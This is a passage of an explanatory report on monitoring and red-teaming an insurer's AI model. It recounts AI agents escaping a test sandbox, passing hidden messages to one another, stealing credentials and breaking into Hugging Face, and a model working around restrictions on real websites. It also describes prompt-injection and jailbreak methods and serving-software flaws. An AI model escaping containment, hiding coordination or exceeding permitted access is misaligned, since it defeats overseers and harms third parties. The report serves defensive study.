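The analyst then searches the older fingerprints and finds three similar invoices from the previous month, one of which the insurer has already paid. For the forty accounts, the alert came after the attempt, and for some after the claim had gone through, but before any payment. It came too late for the claim already paid, which would have stayed hidden if nobody had searched the older fingerprints. The invoices then go to the red team for use in new tests.

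### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of detecting an attack on the model repository in July 2026. The intruder was a system of AI agents working without a person directing each step. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The agents collected credentials from that machine and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

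Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion through a combination of several signals. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts and separate real signals from daily noise.

OpenAI's later account dates the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", but didn't give the exact time. Detection therefore took roughly two to five days.

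Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* list 7,677 actions on the Saturday, more than five a minute. Of the 12,699 actions from Saturday onwards, 91% were over by Sunday night, so if the monitoring detected the intrusion on Monday, it did so after the agents had taken most of their actions.

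Hugging Face closed the two ways in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. An insurer that monitors its assistant only during office hours leaves it unwatched for about three quarters of the week.

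To investigate, Hugging Face had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It had first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

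The insurer can already run a model to review its logs, but its customer assistant may be a poor choice because an assistant trained and filtered to avoid talk of fraud may refuse to analyse a fraudster's messages. A second model without those filters should have no tools and no connection to the claims system, because the logs may contain prompt injections that worked on the assistant.

The intrusion is good evidence that correlating signals can reveal an attack that might otherwise go unnoticed. But Hugging Face was monitoring servers and credentials, not chatbot conversations. The insurer needs to monitor its servers and credentials too, though Hugging Face's success doesn't show how often an analyst would spot someone coaching a false burglary claim.

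### Two weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The intruders were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and went to Hugging Face to look for material related to their test. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company's monitoring had raised alarms well before the breach.

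| Date | What set off the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working | Found that agents had administrator control, took the system offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to Hugging Face |

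The first alert came two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In May, another team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

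In June, the detection worked but the decision-making that followed failed. OpenAI's new rules mostly cover that decision-making: who must be told of an alert, who may stop a test, and what happens if those people can't agree that the alert is false. The insurer would benefit from copying these rules even if it can't afford OpenAI's detectors.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and didn't say how many harmless tests the same monitor would have interrupted. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the staff on call in June didn't stop it.

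OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare evidence to connect their investigations, because neither company's own logs were enough. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

### Late discoveries and banned accounts

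Monitoring can also miss things for months, as it did with Anthropic's fourth break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases where Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one kind of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. They happened during the company's own tests and internal work, where no hostile customer was trying to hide anything. The January break-in also happened during a test, yet it took about seven months to find. That is a reason not to expect too much from monitoring a public service.

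A day earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. These bans look more like a success. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who employed them.

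According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for routine work. They had it write progress reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material. A per-message filter has no reason to block a progress report, and these became revealing only when someone considered what they described and who was behind the accounts. This is the best published example here of monitoring finding something that guardrails would probably pass.

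The bans still came after the harm had begun. The Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russians reported using a fake official email address in May, months before OpenAI's announcement, though OpenAI may have closed the accounts before announcing the bans. Operatives also told their bosses that news outlets had picked up their stories (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). They had reason to exaggerate, so their reports are weak evidence of how much damage they did.

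Other companies sometimes provide the first clue to abuse. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use several AI models, so any one provider sees only part of what they do. The insurer sees even less, so it needs an address where customers and other insurers can report abuse, and someone to read the reports.

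Discovery can also be fast. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account uploaded a fake model that stole credentials from anyone who loaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog's security researchers found the model and that Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The attacker had helped JFrog by testing the program on its own machine, which published the attacker's keys. JFrog found no real victims. Hugging Face gave no warning about a second malicious model uploaded five hours later.

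| Case | How it came to light | Time from first known act |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, November 2026 | Outside researchers | Same day |
| Intrusion, as seen by Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | About 2 to 5 days |
| Intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | An alert, then evidence shared with Hugging Face | 9 days after the breach |
| Russian influence campaign | OpenAI's investigation | Up to 5 months from the May email |
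| Anthropic's fourth break-in | A search for missing transcripts to share with outside investigators | About 7 months |

The quicker discoveries involved attacks on computer systems, where stolen credentials and strange network traffic leave traces that security teams know how to look for. Anthropic's fourth break-in also left traces, but in transcripts that the first search had missed. The Russian operators mostly had a model write ordinary-looking reports. The insurer's fraud cases are more like the Russian operators' work, so the insurer should plan for discoveries that take weeks.

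### Servers that nobody may be watching

All these companies had people whose job was to investigate, but many self-hosted models probably have no one assigned to do this. Security researchers at SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for public servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

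SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reported in early 2026 that the scans had found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. That total overstates how many were open at any one time. More than a third were observed only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* had counted about 21,100 in a one-day snapshot, close to the size of that core.

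Over 48% of the servers advertised that their model could call tools, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. But a server can advertise this ability without having any tools connected, so the share that could open a file or query a database is probably lower. At least 201 servers ran a standard set of instructions that removes a model's safety rules. Depending on the method, the researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, which makes it harder to find someone to warn.

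A scan from outside can't show whether a server's owner keeps logs. But many servers in the persistent core had no login, so even an owner who read every prompt would have no account to suspend. Scans also can't show how often attackers use these servers. Researchers could learn more by running decoys that imitate an open model and record who connects and what they ask for. Decoys would overcount curious visitors and other researchers, and attackers who recognised them would stay away.

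The insurer's model server could end up exposed in the same way after a rushed repair or a change to the network. Anyone who found it could use the model without going through the login, the filters or the log, so the monitoring would miss them. The insurer should therefore scan its own addresses from outside its network every day. It can also compare the amount of text its graphics processors generate with the amount in the log. If the log contains less, someone may be using the model through another route.

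### Attacks that nobody noticed

Published cases cover only what somebody discovered and chose to report, so they omit attackers who never set off an alert and may omit incidents that embarrass a company. Even the Hugging Face intrusion, the subject of several long reports, is not fully documented. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the decision to let the test run. In late September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public traces to describe many actions by the agents that nobody had reported before.

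The insurer can make a rough estimate of what it misses if it has two separate ways of finding fraud. Suppose that in a year its monitoring finds $n_1 = 30$ fraudulent uses of the assistant, its claims investigators find $n_2 = 12$ without seeing the alerts, and $m = 6$ cases are on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the investigators' cases. If it catches half of all cases, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 12}{6} = 60$$

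The two lists contain 36 different cases, which leaves about 24 that nobody noticed. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but they probably aren't, because a clumsy fraudster is easy for both the software and the investigators to catch. If so, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true number of missed cases is higher than 24.

It is harder to know what would have happened without monitoring. Hugging Face's intruders might have done much more damage on the Tuesday, or they might already have found what they wanted. None of the published cases includes a comparable service that went unmonitored. The insurer could learn something by running a new alert in shadow for a month, without acting on it, and later checking how many of the frauds investigators found had set it off before payment. It would have to let through some payments that it could have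 stopped, so the test makes sense only for an alert the insurer is thinking of dropping or isn't yet sure it needs.

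## Repeating red-team tests and what they find first

Monitoring reveals an attack only after somebody has tried it. Red-teaming gives the insurer a chance to find the weakness first, by having its own testers attack the system as a fraudster would. The testers first attacked the bare model, before anything was built around it. They now attack the finished assistant, and must keep doing so because the assistant, the software it runs on and the attackers' methods all change.

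### One round of testing

A round starts with a list of harms that matter to this application. With a general collection of harmful prompts, the testers would spend most of their time on weapons and malware, which hardly anyone asks an insurer about. The insurer's list has four harms: the assistant reveals another customer's policy, opens a claim nobody asked for, coaches a false claim, or promises cover that the policy excludes. For each harm, the testers write down what the attacker controls, which is the first step in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A customer controls their own messages and uploads. A criminal who has broken into a plumber's invoicing system controls only the invoices, but those reach many customers.

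The testers also agree in advance how to grade what they find. Oathout and colleagues combine their scores for the request and the reply into one severity grade. A working security scanner counts as a medium problem if the user wanted it for their own code, but as a critical one if the user had named someone they meant to attack. For the insurer, a list of what adjusters look for is a minor problem if a burglary victim asks for it, but a serious one if the customer has said that the burglary never happened.

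The testers then attack a full copy of the assistant, including its login, filters, tools and log, but with fictional customers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a common complaint that testers focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the system around it. A test of the model alone would have counted the hidden instruction in the plumber's invoice as a successful attack, even though the permission check stopped it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend reporting results for the model and the system separately.

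A simulation can be realistic enough to predict what will happen in live use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. It then applied what it had learned to the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

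A human tester confirms each finding by repeating the test. If the assistant appears to disclose a neighbour's policy number, the tester also checks whether the number exists, because a language model can invent a convincing one. An invented number is also a fault, but it needs a different fix from a real disclosure.

The fix for a successful attack depends on which layer should have stopped it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a weekly cycle in which outsiders spend four days attacking an AI agent protected by two guard models, one for prompts and one for replies. The developers spend the next three days retraining the guards. Each successful attack becomes training data for the prompt guard if the prompt was recognisably harmful, or for the reply guard if the prompt was acceptable and the reply turned harmful.

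Lenin and colleagues add each attack on their reply guard to its training data, paired with a safe reply to the same prompt. They do this because an earlier version handled only 13.9% of such pairs correctly. Its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt and very little on the reply. The insurer can likewise store each attack with a closely matched harmless example, to check that a fix doesn't also block honest customers.

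Finally, the attack and its twin become a permanent test that every later version of the assistant must pass before release. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would include known jailbreaks, prompt injections, doctored documents, attempts to extract private data, misuse of tools and attempts to overload the service. Passing means that the old vulnerabilities are still fixed, but it is little evidence about new ones, so every round also needs attacks that have not been tried on the assistant before.

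### What should trigger a new round

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends repeating red-team tests, especially after a structural change to the application. Smaller changes matter too, because a new model or prompt can change the assistant's behaviour even if the application's code stays the same, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out.

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | What the insurer runs |
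|---|---|---|
| New weights or fine-tuning | The model may refuse different things, and an activation probe may no longer fit | Everything, including expert tests |
| Compression | Protections can weaken while ordinary performance stays the same | All saved tests and a new automated search |
| New system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | One added sentence may conflict with a safety rule | All saved tests, plus new attacks on the changed rule |
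| New tool or wider permission | A mistake that used to produce text can now produce an action | A new list of harms, then expert tests |
| New guardrail or threshold | The layers may interact in unexpected ways | All saved tests and their harmless twins |
| Newly published attack type | The assistant is the same, but attackers have a new method | That method, adapted to insurance |

New weights can also endanger the server that loads them. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the serving program vLLM that let an attacker run code on an operator's server by publishing a malicious model. The flaw affected only servers running in a particular mode, and version 0.22.0 fixed it. The insurer should therefore recheck the server whenever it changes the model, and retest the model whenever it updates the server.

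If the insurer edits the system prompt every week, it can't hire experts each time. It can run the saved tests automatically after every edit, run a longer automated search for attacks each month, and bring in experts a few times a year or when the assistant gains a new capability.

### Software, experts and bounties

The insurer has three sources of attacks, and they differ in what they cost and what they tend to find.

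| | What the insurer pays for | What it covers well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Computing time and some checking of results | Thousands of variations, after every change | Harms that depend on knowing the business |
| Hired experts | Hours, whether or not they find anything | Attacks with several steps, and flaws in how people use the assistant | Rare failures that need many tries |
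| Public bounty | Rewards for valid findings, and staff to sort the rest | Methods that the insurer's own testers wouldn't think of | Dull weaknesses that earn a small reward |

Automated attackers have become much stronger. In a test on GPT-5.1, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful prompt injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI doesn't report how much effort either side made, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in the number of attempts. Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest projects of that kind. OpenAI keeps it for internal use, so the insurer has to use weaker attackers.

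Two weaker models may be worth using as attackers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared models over 400 attempts to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen password on another service, so it could miss attacks that move between services. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. If its runs were independent, three of them would include at least one success about 91% of the time ($1 - 0.44^3$). Gemini Flash-Lite is better for checking whether a known vulnerability is fixed, and GPT-4o-mini is better for finding unknown ones.

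Expert red-teaming is expensive when the defences are good. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one serious weakness. At an assumed $150 an hour, that time would cost about $260,000. Experts should find weaknesses in the insurer's assistant much sooner, and a former claims investigator might think of frauds that no attacking model would.

A bounty needs rules to prevent cheating. In Lenin and colleagues' competition, a similarity filter removes duplicate entries, and entrants may not attack the automated judge instead of the agent. The organisers also plant secrets in the agent's files and count an attack as successful if the exact secret appears. The insurer could use the fictional policy numbers from its tripwires in the same way. It should not invite the public to attack the live assistant, because a successful attack could expose a real customer's data.

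### Attackers that wander off and judges that disagree

An attack can fail because the target model resisted it or because the attacking model was ineffective. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) set out to measure the difference. It used a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, trained to attack other models, against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten turns for each goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak.

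In early trials with 30-turn conversations, the attacker drifted from its goal after about 15 turns and began copying the target model's polite tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. A tester who looked only at the final score would have concluded that the target had resisted 30 turns of pressure, although roughly half of them contained no real attack. Owiredu-Ashley says the attacker drifted because it had learned from single messages and had never seen a long conversation. Shorter conversations and a firm instruction to stay on task reduced the problem.

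Models used to write attacks can also refuse. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a special model. Suppose the insurer asks a model like GPT-4 for 100 attacks, gets 15, and three of them succeed. If the insurer counts refusals as failed attacks, it records a success rate of 3%, even though 20% of the attacks that reached the assistant succeeded.

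Even the specially trained attacker refused three times, always against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but the five conversations with Gemini had 41 turns in total, so refusals took up about 7% of them. That is too small a share to explain much. The small number of conversations is a larger problem. Attacks succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude and one of five with each of the other two models. With four successes in 15, the overall rate could plausibly be between 8% and 55%, so the results can't be used to rank the three models.

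Three judges scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges scored it 4 or more. The judges agreed on all four jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which makes no difference to the insurer. But Owiredu-Ashley reports that relying on one judge would have produced a wrong verdict in several other turns. The three models under attack served as the judges, so each one graded some of its own replies.

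Automated judges did better in a larger check. For *CART*, a framework for automated red-teaming from Microsoft Research, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) had six models review 282 pass-or-fail verdicts by a seventh. The six agreed with the original verdict 98.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 40% one, but not to measure rare successes reliably. A judge that is wrong 1.1% of the time will make about three mistakes in 300 tests, which is as many as the successes expected at a true rate of 1%. The insurer's staff should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the reported failures.

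The choice of attacker affected the results far more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with every pairing of seven attackers and seven judges, and the measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. Differences between attackers accounted for 74% of the variation and differences between judges for less than 6%. The rest came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be separated because each pairing ran only once.

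This makes it risky to compare one round with the next. If the insurer's success rate falls from 20% to 10% after it switches to a cheaper attacker, the assistant may be no safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that many claims about which system is safer rest on such comparisons. The insurer can avoid this mistake by using the same attacker, judge and goals in every round and reporting results from newer attackers separately.

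### Three hundred failures and a 1% success rate

Chance can also mislead a tester who has a perfect attacker and a perfect judge. Suppose the insurer tries 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

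So the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the attacks are independent. If the 300 attacks are really 20 ideas with 15 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the insurer has only 20 independent tries and the upper limit rises to about 14%. The true limit lies somewhere between the original figure and 14%, and adding new ideas lowers it faster than adding new wordings. The limit also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers used.

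Saved tests need to be repeated for the same reason. If an attack still works once in twenty tries after a fix, a single rerun will miss it 95% of the time. The insurer has to run that attack 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching it. With 200 saved attacks, that makes 11,800 runs. Software can finish these overnight if it runs many at once, but doing them by hand would be impractical.

The results of several rounds can be added together only if nothing that affects the success rate changed between them, and most rounds take place because something did change. If nothing had changed over a year, twelve monthly rounds of 300 failed attacks each would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.08%.

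### How far ahead the defender was

The purpose of all this work is to find a weakness before an attacker uses it. *Lead time* is the interval between the defender's discovery and the first known exploitation:

$$L = t_{\text{exploited}} - t_{\text{found}}$$

A positive lead time means the defender was first. If nobody is known to have exploited the weakness, the lead time has no final value yet, because someone may exploit it later or may already have done so unnoticed.

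OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the best-known case of a weakness found by repeated testing. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could test it in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, a malicious email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

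The automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, some using strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and had released the update by 22 December 2025. OpenAI says it is finding new strategies before they appear in real attacks. That is credible, but the lead time can't be calculated because OpenAI didn't publish the date of discovery and nobody has reported an attack that used this class.

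Outsiders were quicker to find other weaknesses. Within days of the browser's launch in October 2025, users were posting prompt injections that worked on Atlas (Fortune, 2025). One showed how a web page could make the agent replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. These were demonstrations rather than crimes, but OpenAI had started its own testing long before the launch and hadn't closed the holes. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts regard the risk as part of how such agents work.

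### Hours between a warning and an attack

Flaws in serving software have better dates, because maintainers publish security advisories and researchers run decoy servers, called *honeypots*, that record attacks. The most precise timeline concerns LMDeploy, a program for running open-weight models. It would fetch an image from any web address in a user's message, including addresses inside the operator's private network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives these times, all in UTC:

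| Event in April 2026 | Time | Before the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory appears on the project's own page | 18 April, 15:09 | 3 days 12 hours |
| Advisory appears in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| First attack on Sysdig's honeypot | 22 April, 03:35 | |

Nobody had published a working attack by then. The advisory named the affected file and the missing check, and Sysdig believes these details were enough to build an attack. The attacker spent eight minutes using the model server to look for cloud credentials, databases and other internal services. Sysdig set up its honeypot only after the advisory appeared, so it couldn't have seen an earlier attack.

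The pattern was similar for LiteLLM, a *gateway* that passes requests from applications to models and holds the keys to both. Its maintainers published an advisory on 20 April 2026 about a flaw that let outsiders read its database, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), citing Sysdig's observations, reports that attacks began about 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a public database of vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed a different LiteLLM flaw as exploited, according to Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE*.

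In September 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found two more flaws in LiteLLM by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search its source code (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). One flaw let anyone start a session with a made-up key. The other was in the feature for writing custom guardrails, and let a logged-in attacker take full control of the server. Adding a guardrail also adds software that someone can attack, so the red team's list of targets should include the guardrails.

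Wiz also scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all, a weakness that takes no research to find. A week before Shriki's article, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Wiz's honeypots had already recorded attempts to steal credentials and run commands on such servers.

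Other flaws became public without any known attack. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed a flaw in how it processed video. Orca Security knew of no exploitation when the flaw was disclosed, and it could affect only operators that served video models. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960* describes another vLLM flaw, with a published example of an attack but no sign that anyone had used it. Exploiting it required a valid login, which probably made it less attractive to attackers.

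| Who was first, as far as anyone knows | Weakness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The defender | New class of injections against Atlas, fixed by December 2025 | Unknown, with no reported abuse |
| The defender | LMDeploy image flaw, April 2026 | At least 3.5 days |
| The defender | LiteLLM database flaw, April 2026 | At least 36 hours |
| The defender | Two vLLM flaws, 2026 | No known exploitation at the time of the reports |
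| Outside researchers | Two LiteLLM flaws, September 2026 | Unknown |
| Outside users | Clipboard trick against Atlas, October 2025 | None, since the public demonstration came first |
| The attacker | Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Negative, by about two to five days |

Defenders found the weakness first in most of these cases, but the list doesn't reliably show how often that happens. Companies like to publish what they fixed in time, and an attacker who finds a weakness first tries to keep it secret. The table contains no bounty findings. Anthropic's figures for red-team hours measure how hard its system was to break, not whether an outsider had already broken it.

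The April cases are also less reassuring for operators than for maintainers. LMDeploy's maintainers knew about the flaw at least three and a half days before the first known attack. An insurer that watched only GitHub's main database would have had 12.5 hours. If it installed updates once every 30 days, the chance of an update falling in that window was under 2%. Following the project's own page would have given it three more days. The insurer can also block its model server from contacting any address it doesn't need, which would have made the LMDeploy flaw far less useful to attackers even before anyone knew about it.

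### Whether repetition works

A proper test of repeated red-teaming would randomly assign half of a group of similar assistants to one large test before launch, and the other half to the same number of tester hours spread over a year. Attackers who had taken no part in those tests would then count the weaknesses that remained. No such experiment appears to have been published.

The CART study comes closest to a controlled comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested models with stored prompts sent unchanged and with an automated, adaptive attacker, which used the result of each test to choose the next. All seven models failed more often against the adaptive attacker on the two collections of standard harm tests and tests for agents. On a third collection, Kimi failed 0% to 5.5% of tests with the stored prompts, depending on the judge, and at least 8.1% with the adaptive attackers.

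This evidence supports learning from results within one run, but does not show that testing again next month helps. It also favours the adaptive method, which is designed to return to categories where it has already succeeded, so ten failures might be ten versions of one weakness. The insurer has good reason to run both adaptive tests and stored prompts, because the stored prompts sometimes found problems that the adaptive runs missed. In one comparison of how models handled tools, four of the seven models had a risk score of zero under adaptive testing but not under the stored prompts.

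Lenin and colleagues' weekly competition could provide better evidence because it repeats the same cycle and attributes each success to a layer. They haven't published results for each cycle, so it's unclear whether attackers need longer each week or move on to other methods.

Retesting after a change is justified even without such an experiment, because results for the old weights don't apply to the assistant that customers now use. The case for scheduled tests of an unchanged system is weaker, because it depends on how quickly attackers' methods develop. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining at regular intervals on examples it had labelled itself. That suggests the insurer can test for new jailbreaks monthly, though it has to deal with new flaws in its serving software within hours.

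### Whether a fix stops more than one attack

Repeating red-team tests is worth much more if each fix also stops related attacks. The most encouraging figures come from OpenAI, which has used progressively stronger automated attackers to train each main model since GPT-5.3. One kind of prompt injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it didn't achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests.

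GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red had not trained on the test environments, so the improvement carries over to new situations. But GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so the figure shows how well the model resists GPT-Red, and a different attacker might do better. OpenAI says that further training has already turned up new threats that break existing models. The model was also not compared with one that was identical except for this training, so other improvements may account for part of the gain. The 0.05% rate is per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

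HaloGuard's results have a similar limitation. A second round of training, aimed at the guard's mistakes, raised the English version's average F1 score on six public tests from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of its false alarms. The multilingual version improved more, from 64.9 to 83.1. But Lenin and colleagues built the corrective examples for this training from cases the guard had got wrong on the same benchmark, so some of that gain may not carry over to other conversations.

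Fixing one problem can also make another worse. In an earlier round, the newly corrected English guard detected 72.6% of the points where a reply turned harmful, against 47.6% for a blend of the old and new versions. But its overall F1 score was lower, at 76.3 against 81.0. Lenin and colleagues released a blend. An insurer that reran only the attack it had just fixed would have seen the improvement but missed the lower overall F1 score.

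The insurer can test whether a fix generalises. When a tester finds a way to get coaching for a false claim, two people each write ten variations of the attack without seeing the other's. The engineers use the first ten to build the fix and don't see the second ten until the fix is finished. If it stops all of the first set but only four of the second, it depends on the attack's wording. The engineers then have to look for one that doesn't, such as a narrower permission, or accept that they will have to patch this weakness again.
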